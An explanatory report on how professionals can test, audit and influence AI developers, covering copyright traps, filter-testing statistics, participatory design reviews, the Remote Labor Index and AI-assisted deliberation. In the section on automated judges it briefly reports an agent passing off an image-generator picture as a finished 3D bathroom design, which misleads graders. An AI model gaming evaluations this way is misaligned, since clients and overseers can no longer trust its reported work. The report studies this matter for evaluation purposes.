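An author can get a sound false positive rate if she prepares before the crawler arrives. She has a program write 1,000 meaningless sentences, picks one at random, hides it in her web pages and keeps the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, she measures how surprising it finds each of the 1,000. If she accuses the developer only when the published sentence is among the *k* least surprising, her risk of a false accusation is

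false positive rate = k / 1,000

With *k* = 1, the test has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly incriminating the developer of a model that never saw her pages. This calculation is valid because the published sentence was chosen at random, so nothing but its publication distinguishes it from the others.

To test whether a model remembers a hidden sentence, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted sequences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on those books. Long sequences repeated many times gave a detection score of 0.75, meaning that the test ranked a planted sequence above an unused one three times out of four. Guessing would be right half the time.

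One such result is weak evidence, but many together can be strong. Suppose a publisher plants 40 sequences, each with an unpublished twin. At the rate Meeus and colleagues found, the model should favour about 30 of the planted sequences over their twins. If it hadn't been trained on any of them, the chance of it favouring 30 or more would be about one in 900.

Developers often remove repeated text before training, which would also remove many traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes planting slightly different versions of a sequence instead of exact copies. The test also needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

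A tester can also switch off web search and try to make a model reproduce a long passage. If the model reproduces several paragraphs of a novel word for word, that is good evidence that it learned from a copy of the novel, but the tester can't tell from this which copy it was. If the author opted her own website out, the model may have learned the passage from someone else's website.

None of these methods can show that a developer kept a promise to leave a work out of training, because a model may have been trained on a book but retain too little of it for any test to detect.

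### How many trial requests are enough

Promises about outputs are easier to check. Suppose a filter fails on a share *p* of forbidden requests. The chance that *n* requests in a row all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

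| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 475 trials in total to bring it back to 1%.

The calculation holds only for the kind of request tested. Sending the same sentence 300 times shows little about other sentences, so an association should have members write a long list of realistic requests and draw from it at random. It should test names and descriptions separately, with 300 trials each, include some lawful requests, and use accounts that the company can't recognise. Any update to the model or filter makes the result outdated.

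The most useful trials are those run before the demand is made, because later results can be compared with them. If 90 of 300 requests returned an imitation in February and 15 of the same 300 do so in June, the service has clearly changed. Nobody published such a comparison in the Sora 2 dispute.

### Lawsuits and audits

American courts let each side of a lawsuit demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. This can establish facts that no outside test can, such as whether engineers deleted a set of files or only discussed deleting them. In the class action against Anthropic, the parties ended up with a list of the books that qualified for payment.

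Few professionals can use this route, because it is expensive and the claim has to survive early attempts to dismiss it. Courts often keep the documents confidential, so the plaintiffs' lawyers may learn what a model was trained on without being allowed to tell other authors. If the case settles, that information may never become public.

An audit clause can provide similar access at lower cost, but the licensor has to negotiate it before signing. For example, a collecting society might license 20,000 drawings for three years. After the term ends, its auditor picks 300 of them at random and searches the developer's new dataset for their digital fingerprints. If none turns up, the same arithmetic as for trial requests shows that fewer than about 1% of the drawings, or 200, are likely to remain.

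The auditor also needs proof that this dataset is the one the developer used. A good clause would therefore cover the training logs as well as the files, and let the society choose the auditor.

### Did the professionals cause the change?

A company may keep its promise for reasons unrelated to the people who asked for it. To find out, an organiser should record:

1. The position beforehand, including the policy's text, test results and anything the company has already planned.
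2. The date and exact wording of the demand.
3. The date and exact wording of the change.
4. The rival explanations, such as a lawsuit, a business deal or a new product, and what each would lead one to expect.

A developer agreed to block the names of members of the illustrators' association. If the list includes obscure illustrators who appear only in the association's letter, it is hard to explain except by the letter. A developer that feared copyright suits would probably have started with famous characters, which the law protects better than style. One that wanted a licensing deal would have protected its future partner first.

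Open Future, a European think tank, traced its influence on the EU's template by comparing texts in this way. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* reports that the template follows the categories of data sources Open Future had proposed, but replaces Open Future's precise figures with broad ranges. The match is decent evidence of influence, though it would be stronger if Open Future could show that officials had not already been using similar categories.

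An organiser could get better evidence by asking the developer to leave a draft of its decision with a third party before consulting anyone. Comparing the draft with the final version would show what changed during the consultation, although the developer could have changed its mind for other reasons.

If a company makes a concession because illustrators sued it, they influenced it through the lawsuit. Legal risk is an alternative explanation to their influence only when someone else created that risk.

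The table applies the method to the main cases in which people asked for a change. "Strong" means that the change closely matches what they asked for and no other explanation fits as well. "Moderate" means that another cause could have produced much the same result, and "weak" means that another explanation fits at least as well. The ratings are judgments about whether the request influenced the change, not whether anyone benefited.

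| Case | Before | Demand | Change | Main rival explanation | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning's registry and Stability AI | Images in the dataset | Opt-outs, by March 2023 | Removal reported, 2024 | Other legal risk | Strong, if the removal happened |
| BigCode's opt-outs | Code included by default | Requests, to November 2023 | Named repositories removed | None obvious | Strong |
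| Norwegian newspapers | No payment for training | November 2023 | Paid agreement, December 2025 | The library's own plans | Strong |
| Anthropic settlement | No payment | Class action | $1.5 billion, approved July 2026 | None obvious | Strong |
| Screenwriters' AI rules | No such rules | 2023 strike | 2023 contract | None obvious | Strong |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | 2026 talks | Value test | None obvious; a cheap concession | Strong |
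| Politico's AI tools | Two tools launched | Grievances, from August 2024 | Agreement to end them, May 2026 | The tools' errors | Strong |
| DeviantArt's default | Training allowed | Protest, November 2022 | Reversed in two days | None obvious | Strong |
| "Sky" voice | Voice available | Johansson's objection, May 2024 | Voice paused | None obvious | Strong |
| Performers in Sora 2 | Opt-in, poorly enforced | Complaints, October 2025 | Stronger filter announced that month | Repairs already planned | Moderate |
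| Characters in Sora 2 | Opt-out | Complaints after launch | New control promised, 3 October 2025 | Hopes of a licensing deal | Moderate |
| Seedance | Stars and characters available | February 2026 | Agreement with studios, August 2026 | For actors, the studios' pressure | Strong for studios, weak for actors |
| Authors' styles in ChatGPT | Imitation allowed | No single dated demand | Refusals, July 2026 | Copyright lawsuits | Weak |
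| OpenAI's clinicians | August 2025 model | Answers and ratings | October 2025 update | OpenAI's other training work | Moderate |
| Legal workshops | No shared framework | August 2023 | None reported | Not applicable | None |
| Comedians' workshops | Refusals of their material | August 2023 | None reported | Not applicable | None |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Company's own text | 2023 vote | A model trained on the public's text | Chance differences in training | Strong, for a research model |
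| OpenAI's public rankings | Earlier Model Spec | 2025 study | Some new wording, October 2025 | The clinicians' advice | Moderate |
| ChatGPT's "adult mode" | Launch planned | Council's objection, January 2026 | Postponed by March | Faulty age check | Weak |

The public constitution has the best evidence that it made a difference, because Anthropic trained two models that differed only in the text they followed. OpenAI could have done the same by training one model with its clinicians' answers and another without them. Its published comparisons show that the model improved, but not how much of that was due to the clinicians.

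Demands that a company ignored seldom leave a public record, so the table contains too few failures. Its many strong ratings therefore don't mean that professionals usually get what they ask for.

### How often participants hold power

Reviews of participatory AI projects are less encouraging, partly because they include projects that achieved little. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 of their authors. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them contribute to choices about the model, such as what it should optimise.

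Project leaders picked most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Of the 68 that gathered people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing.

No project let participants decide against using AI, but the search may have missed projects that did. The researchers looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a community that rejected AI at the first meeting would probably not have produced one.

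*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer review, covers 131 projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian work. It records the stages at which people took part, and in many projects they took part at more than one.

| Stage | Projects, of 131 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
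| Model development | 9 |

Mushkani classed 39 projects as led by communities and only six as public consultation, which seems to contradict Delgado and colleagues. The difference probably arises because Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, which excluded most of the projects that merely asked for opinions. He also searched mainly in English and German. Both reviews found that outsiders rarely take part in building the model itself. The share was about 10% in Delgado and colleagues' review, and 12% for training and 7% for development in Mushkani's.

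Suresh and colleagues based their "participatory ceiling" on Delgado's framework. They rated ranking outputs as consultation in every respect, and public rule-writing slightly higher for its goals and choice of participants. UbuntuAI, one of the few projects to go further, was an exploratory scheme in which African artists would build a dataset together, license it and share the payments.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes three projects in detail. In the one where participants most clearly had power, it also came from control over data. Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, and insisted that any technology built on them should primarily benefit Māori. In another project, more than 400 volunteers built translation tools for African languages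 and chose their own roles. They had real power over the work, but companies could still take the shared results and profit from them.

Birhane and colleagues warn that the benefits of participation, such as knowledge and confidence, can be gradual and hard to measure. A process may therefore be worth more to its participants than the number of decisions it changed would suggest. This is a fair defence of a community project, but a weaker one of a company that announces that professionals shaped its product, because that is a claim about decisions.

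### Participation for show

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, gave the public access to it in protest. Fortune (2024) reported that they had accepted an invitation to be testers and "creative partners" but came to believe that OpenAI was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists. According to the protesters' letter, quoted in Digital Trends, about 300 artists had been offered access. The protesters objected to how OpenAI ran the programme but did not oppose AI as a tool for art.

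In the letter, the artists refused to act as unpaid testers or "PR puppets", or to serve as a source of training data. They also accused OpenAI of wanting only positive publicity from them. By the next morning, more than 630 people had signed, according to Quartz. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reports that public access lasted about three hours before OpenAI shut it down.

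OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and helped prioritize new features and safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). It said that participation was voluntary, that feedback was optional, and that it supported artists with free access, grants and events. Testers only had to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details.

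The two accounts could both be true, since artists may have influenced which editing features came first without having a say over training data, pay or the release. To help distinguish influence from publicity, Mushkani proposes recording at least the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they affected, and how their input reached those decisions. OpenAI's reply covers the first two in general terms. It doesn't name any feature or safeguard that artists changed, though the company could have done so without identifying anyone.

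OpenAI had made artists a more specific promise that May. It announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and choose whether the company could train on them. The tool was due by 2025, according to *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024). Some creators immediately objected that it would do nothing about the works OpenAI had already collected.

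The deadline passed without the tool. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025), OpenAI last gave a public update in August 2024, when it said the tool was "still in development". *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) reports that a former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", and could not remember anyone working on it. One person's memory doesn't prove that nobody did, and software projects often run late for ordinary reasons. Newton-Rex, the critic of opt-outs, feared that even a finished tool would mainly help the company defend its use of creative work, since most creators would never hear of it.

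Media Manager's failure was at least easy to see, because OpenAI had given a date and described what the tool would do. Most promises to "work with creators" include neither a date nor a description. An association that receives a similar offer could ask the developer to give a few hundred of its members a trial version within three months, and to name a person who will explain any delay. If the developer won't agree to that, the association shouldn't help announce the tool.

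## What still works as models become more capable

A concession can lose its value after a company grants it. Professionals have influence because developers and employers need something from them or can't easily avoid them, and more capable models could change that. The table separates what has already changed from what people only expect to change.

| Channel | What it depends on | What has already changed | What is still a forecast |
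|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs and licences | Developers need new human work | Developers also train on other models' output, and by trial and reward | They will stop paying for human work |
| Strikes | Employers need the labour | The best agent's score on a test of freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% | Employers will manage without strikers |
| Expert grading | Experts can judge the work | An automated judge overrated new models two- to threefold | Experts will miss the mistakes too |
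| Complaints and public pressure | A few companies can grant the demand | Anyone can run a downloaded model without its developer's filter | Most users will do so |
| Written rules | A rule covers the case | OpenAI has organised its Model Spec around five values | Models will apply a profession's norms correctly |

### The need for new human work

Owners who refuse to license their work have leverage only if the developer needs the work. Two training methods reduce that need. The first uses examples written by an existing model. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that AI companies try to train on the output of rivals' leading models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. When the task is writing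 computer code, a program can check whether the code runs, so nobody has to write an ideal answer.

OpenAI has described a small case in which this kind of training replaced written guidance. The Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work on difficult calculations, but by March 2026 newer models were learning to do so through reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't tell how much the leading models rely on either method, even from the EU's training-data summaries. So it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that licences for old work will lose value as these methods spread.

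Developers may need people's judgment for longer in comedy and therapy than in programming, because a program can test code but can't reliably test whether a joke is funny or a reply comforts a grieving widow. Even in those fields, developers can reuse one set of judgments many times, as OpenAI does with the physicians' criteria in HealthBench.

Models also can't generate new facts, such as yesterday's court ruling or the result of a new clinical trial. A licence that lets a model look up current articles may therefore hold its value better than one for training on an archive. Some developers also commission new work. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) mentions the hourly rates that experts earn through the company Mercor. This helps the experts who get the work, but not colleagues whose old articles developers no longer want.

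### The Remote Labor Index and the power to strike

A strike works if an employer can't get the work done without the strikers. The closest measure of whether AI could do that work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), built from 240 freelance projects in fields including product design, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

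An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through a task by itself, gets the brief and files the professional got. Three people then compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, put the July figure at 16.1%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other recent models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

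Part of the increase since 2025 may come from a better setup for the agents. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted it or the budget ran out. An employer could set up agents in the same way, so the higher scores are still relevant to a strike.

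Cost is a weaker reason to replace people than the scores suggest. The budget for Fable 5 was up to $150 per project, not far below the $200 a professional charged for the median project. But prices are falling, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per unit of text than the previous version.

The index also leaves out much of the work unions bargain over. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, teamwork and projects that require talking to the client, so the index doesn't cover performing on a set, writing in a team or treating a patient. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean a studio could replace 41.3% of its striking actors or writers.

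The result matters more for designers and animators. Suppose a studio's designers strike and the studio gives 100 of their assignments to an agent that performs as well as Fable 5.2 did on the index. About 41 of the results would be usable. Someone would have to identify them, and the people who can do that may also be on strike. If 95 were usable, the studio could accept everything and repair the few failures later.

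Long projects don't offer much protection either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. A union should therefore look at which of its members' tasks agents can do now, especially if its next chance to strike is in 2030. Agents improved very fast on the index in 13 months, but a union can't use it to predict when an employer could do without its members.

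### Can experts still judge the work?

Grading a model's answers gives practitioners influence over it only if they can recognise a bad answer. In the index's first tests, the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but at a pass rate of 2.5%, two judges would agree 95% of the time by chance. At a pass rate of 41.3%, chance agreement falls to about half, so later agreement figures will be a better test of the judges. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested more experienced judges and more time for judging.

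Automated judges have not solved the problem. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human judges' rate. The Center then tested the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track which one is better. But a client can't use it to determine how many results are good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply both a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the 3D model was crude.

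The same thing could happen to a scoring sheet written by doctors or lawyers. Their criteria might stay sound while the program applying them starts to score new models too highly. A developer that relies on such a program should pay practitioners to regrade a sample by hand whenever it releases a new model.

AI could also help the experts find mistakes. The agents that criticised other agents' work improved the results, which suggests a similar critic could help a human judge. However, those critics advised other agents rather than people. A person with a confident assistant might stop looking for mistakes that the assistant misses.

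A professional body could test this fairly cheaply. It might give 40 clinicians the same 100 answers, 30 of which contain known errors, and let half the clinicians use an assistant. It would then compare how many errors each group found and how many sound answers each rejected. Some of the errors should be ones the assistant tends to miss.

### Companies that a profession can reach

Bryan Cranston's complaint worked because one company controlled Sora 2. A complaint has less effect when users can download a model, because its developer can't recall the copies and anyone can fine-tune one on a few of an artist's pictures.

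Suppose people make 1,000 imitations of an illustrator's work each month, 900 with commercial services and 100 with downloaded models. The services add a filter that stops 80% of their 900, or 720. If everyone it blocks gives up, 280 imitations remain. If half of them switch to a downloaded model, 640 remain, so the filter still helps but prevents 360 imitations instead of 720.

How many people switch depends partly on how good the open, downloadable models are. Vincent and colleagues note that the best models may keep their lead over open ones, and that using open models can also cost money. As long as the best models keep that lead, it is worth trying to persuade their developers.

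A profession may be able to influence a foreign developer that wants customers or partners in the profession's country. ByteDance, which is based in China, signed an agreement with Hollywood's studios six months after they complained about Seedance. But the studios had characters to license and lawyers to enforce their rights, and an association of illustrators may lack both.

More developers now publish behaviour policies, so a profession has more of them to comment on. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say that leading developers around the world publish them. However, someone who has downloaded a model can train it to ignore its developer's policy.

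Contracts with employers avoid much of this problem. If a publisher promises illustrators that it won't use AI pictures on its covers, the promise applies whichever model made the picture and wherever the developer is based. A union can't stop a stranger from generating pictures at home, but it can still enforce the contract against the publisher.

### From detailed rules to broad values

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around values because it wanted models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. For example, a rule against writing "in the style of" a named novelist may not cover an agent that spends two days planning a series of books for a client. A model that understood why novelists object might handle the case better than one that only knew the rule.

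OpenAI mainly removed style guidance from the Spec, so professions have so far lost few rules that they could have amended. Mowshowitz found that the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

In March 2026, OpenAI made a good case for keeping specific rules. It argued that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but can't settle questions on which people's values differ. If the only rule were to "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions.

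That argument suggests which of a profession's rules will last. OpenAI wrote some rules because earlier models couldn't work out the right behaviour for themselves. A rule that reminds a model to check a court deadline could become unnecessary once models do so reliably without the rule. But greater capability can't settle whether a model should imitate a living illustrator, because illustrators and users want different things. A profession should put most of its effort into rules that deal with such conflicts.

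It can also try to influence how a model interprets the broad values. According to Newsroom America, the new Spec includes a default on following relevant social norms. An association of illustrators could publish its own norms, with examples of where homage becomes copying, and ask OpenAI to use them. It would have to deal with two difficulties:

- A profession may have more than one norm. The Authors Guild and Authors Alliance disagree about training, and a model told to follow writers' norms would have to choose between them.
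- Most of the rules are still only defaults, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains, so a user could probably tell the model to ignore the illustrators' norm.

The new text also warns the model against deciding privately what a user "really" wants. The model can raise points the user may have overlooked, but it should leave the choice to them. If a user asked for a picture in an illustrator's style, a model that followed this guidance might mention that the illustrator takes commissions and then draw the picture anyway. Illustrators who want the model to refuse would still need a rule that requires it.

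Test cases may become a better way to influence a model than the wording of the rules. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of scenarios for checking whether its models follow the Spec, with a few examples for each principle. When a principle is as broad as "care", the examples largely determine what it means in practice. A professional association could submit 20 cases with the answers its members prefer. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, which gives associations at least an opening to propose such cases.

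### AI-assisted deliberation

A profession that wants to influence principles first has to agree on some, and AI can help with that. The best-tested system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. A round took about 15 minutes:

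1. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system chose the best drafts by counting the predictions like votes.
3. The group ranked those drafts, and each person criticised the winner in writing.
4. The system revised the statement in the light of the criticisms, and the group ranked the new versions.

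In one experiment, 75 people acted as mediators and wrote statements for their own groups, earning a bonus if the group preferred their statement to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

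The process also brought people's views closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a group split three to two scored 20 points and a unanimous group scored 100. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group. Scores didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. Views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

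Minorities kept some influence over the text. They made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

A representative group of 200 people later used the system in three weekly one-hour sessions, with similar results. After the discussions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

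Illustrators could use this method to improve rules that narrowly fail a vote. In the Anthropic trial, people voted on fixed sentences, and a poorly worded one simply lost. With this method, members could criticise the wording and see a new version. OpenAI's participants couldn't do that when a model drafted changes from their rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a similar system could run on ordinary chatbots, so an association wouldn't need Google's help. The association should probably avoid a chatbot owned by the developer it is negotiating with.

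We don't yet know whether the method works for very large groups, because the experiments used small ones. A model can read a thousand opinions at once, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the machine is. If 400 illustrators spent 15 minutes on each of 12 rules, they would need 1,200 hours in total.

The main objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind. A critique in Communications of the ACM adds that the experiments didn't measure whether people came to understand or respect their opponents. The machine may only have found wording everyone could accept. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern, summarised in MINT Research's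 *Letter in Science (2025)*, that people may trust the system because they mistake its designers' choices for objectivity.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement without sharing the same view. Such a statement would be useful to a profession if it recorded the disagreement openly. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that misunderstands copyright may agree on a rule that is equally wrong. The process also doesn't require developers to adopt the result.

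### Standing panels

Consultation can take longer than a model stays in use. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the new formula, which weighs ten factors, but the process took 20 years. A standing panel, whose members serve for a fixed term and meet regularly, would remove the need to recruit and brief new people for every decision.

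The kidney case shows that a long consultation can change a technical system, but not that a permanent panel would do as well in three weeks. OpenAI's wellbeing council is the nearest example in this field, but it is unclear whether its unanimous advice delayed "adult mode".

The main objection to a panel is that the company can choose its members and ignore them. A profession could ask to elect the members, limit their terms and publish every disagreement with the company. Members might still come to see problems as the company does, especially if it pays them.

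### Collective data bargaining

An illustrator negotiating alone has little bargaining power, because a developer can replace her drawings. Vincent and colleagues propose that people who produce information form large coalitions and let trusted organisations negotiate for them. The coalitions could bargain over what developers use the work for, what they report and what they pay.

They argue that competition pushes the price of a text towards zero because another copy costs almost nothing to make. Until now, the difficulty of finding and using information has given its producers some protection. AI removes much of that difficulty, and the largest companies then capture most of the value.

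Suppose ten medical publishers cover much the same subjects. If one withdraws, the developer's model does no worse, so that publisher can't command a price. If all ten withdraw, the model scores two points lower on a medical test, which gives the coalition bargaining power. But if three of them then sign separate deals, the developer may recover most of the loss and stop talking to the other seven.

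Existing deals show why creators might want such coalitions. *The Economics of AI Training Data* examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the people who had created the data. It also gives prices of €0.30 to €2 a track for independent music, so a musician with 50 tracks might receive between €15 and €100. Journalists at Le Monde did better, receiving 25% of the revenue, which the study attributes to their union's leverage. Organisations that bargain over data on behalf of individuals are still new, and Vincent and colleagues argue for their proposal but do not report a trial of it.

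Competition law is one obstacle. Freelancers are separate businesses, so an agreement among thousands of them on a minimum price could count as price-fixing. Vincent and colleagues want governments to state which kinds of joint bargaining are legal, and to create exemptions where necessary.

The more serious objection is that developers may be able to replace even a large coalition's work. In small-model tests by Fan and colleagues, news publishers were largely replaceable. A coalition would therefore need evidence that developers lose something without its members' work. Medical publishers have a little evidence of this kind, while novelists have almost none.

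Large companies may also dominate a coalition. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports artists' complaints that major rights holders and AI companies negotiate licensing deals without them and keep the terms secret. Publishers often claim to defend creators, but the New York Times once fought freelance writers in court. To represent creators, a coalition would need to give them their own votes and a fixed share of the money.

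### Rights set by law

A legal right doesn't depend on whether a developer or employer still needs the people who hold it. Spain's 2021 Riders Law requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that influence working conditions and employment, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive adds rules on human oversight, review and consultation for companies that organise work through digital platforms.

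These laws show that governments can give workers rights over software that manages them, but they don't give an illustrator any rights over a model trained on her drawings. A similar law for generative models could require a publisher to consult its freelancers before using AI for covers, or require a developer to answer a professional body's objections in writing. Professionals would then be consulted instead of just informed, but they still couldn't block a decision.

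Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation will be enough without collective bargaining. AI companies have political influence, laws respond slowly, and governments find it hard to coordinate across borders. Large rights holders also lobby, and may obtain rules that suit them better than the people who made the work. A professional body that asks for a new legal right should therefore ask that it belong to the worker, so that a publisher can't use it or sign it away on her behalf.
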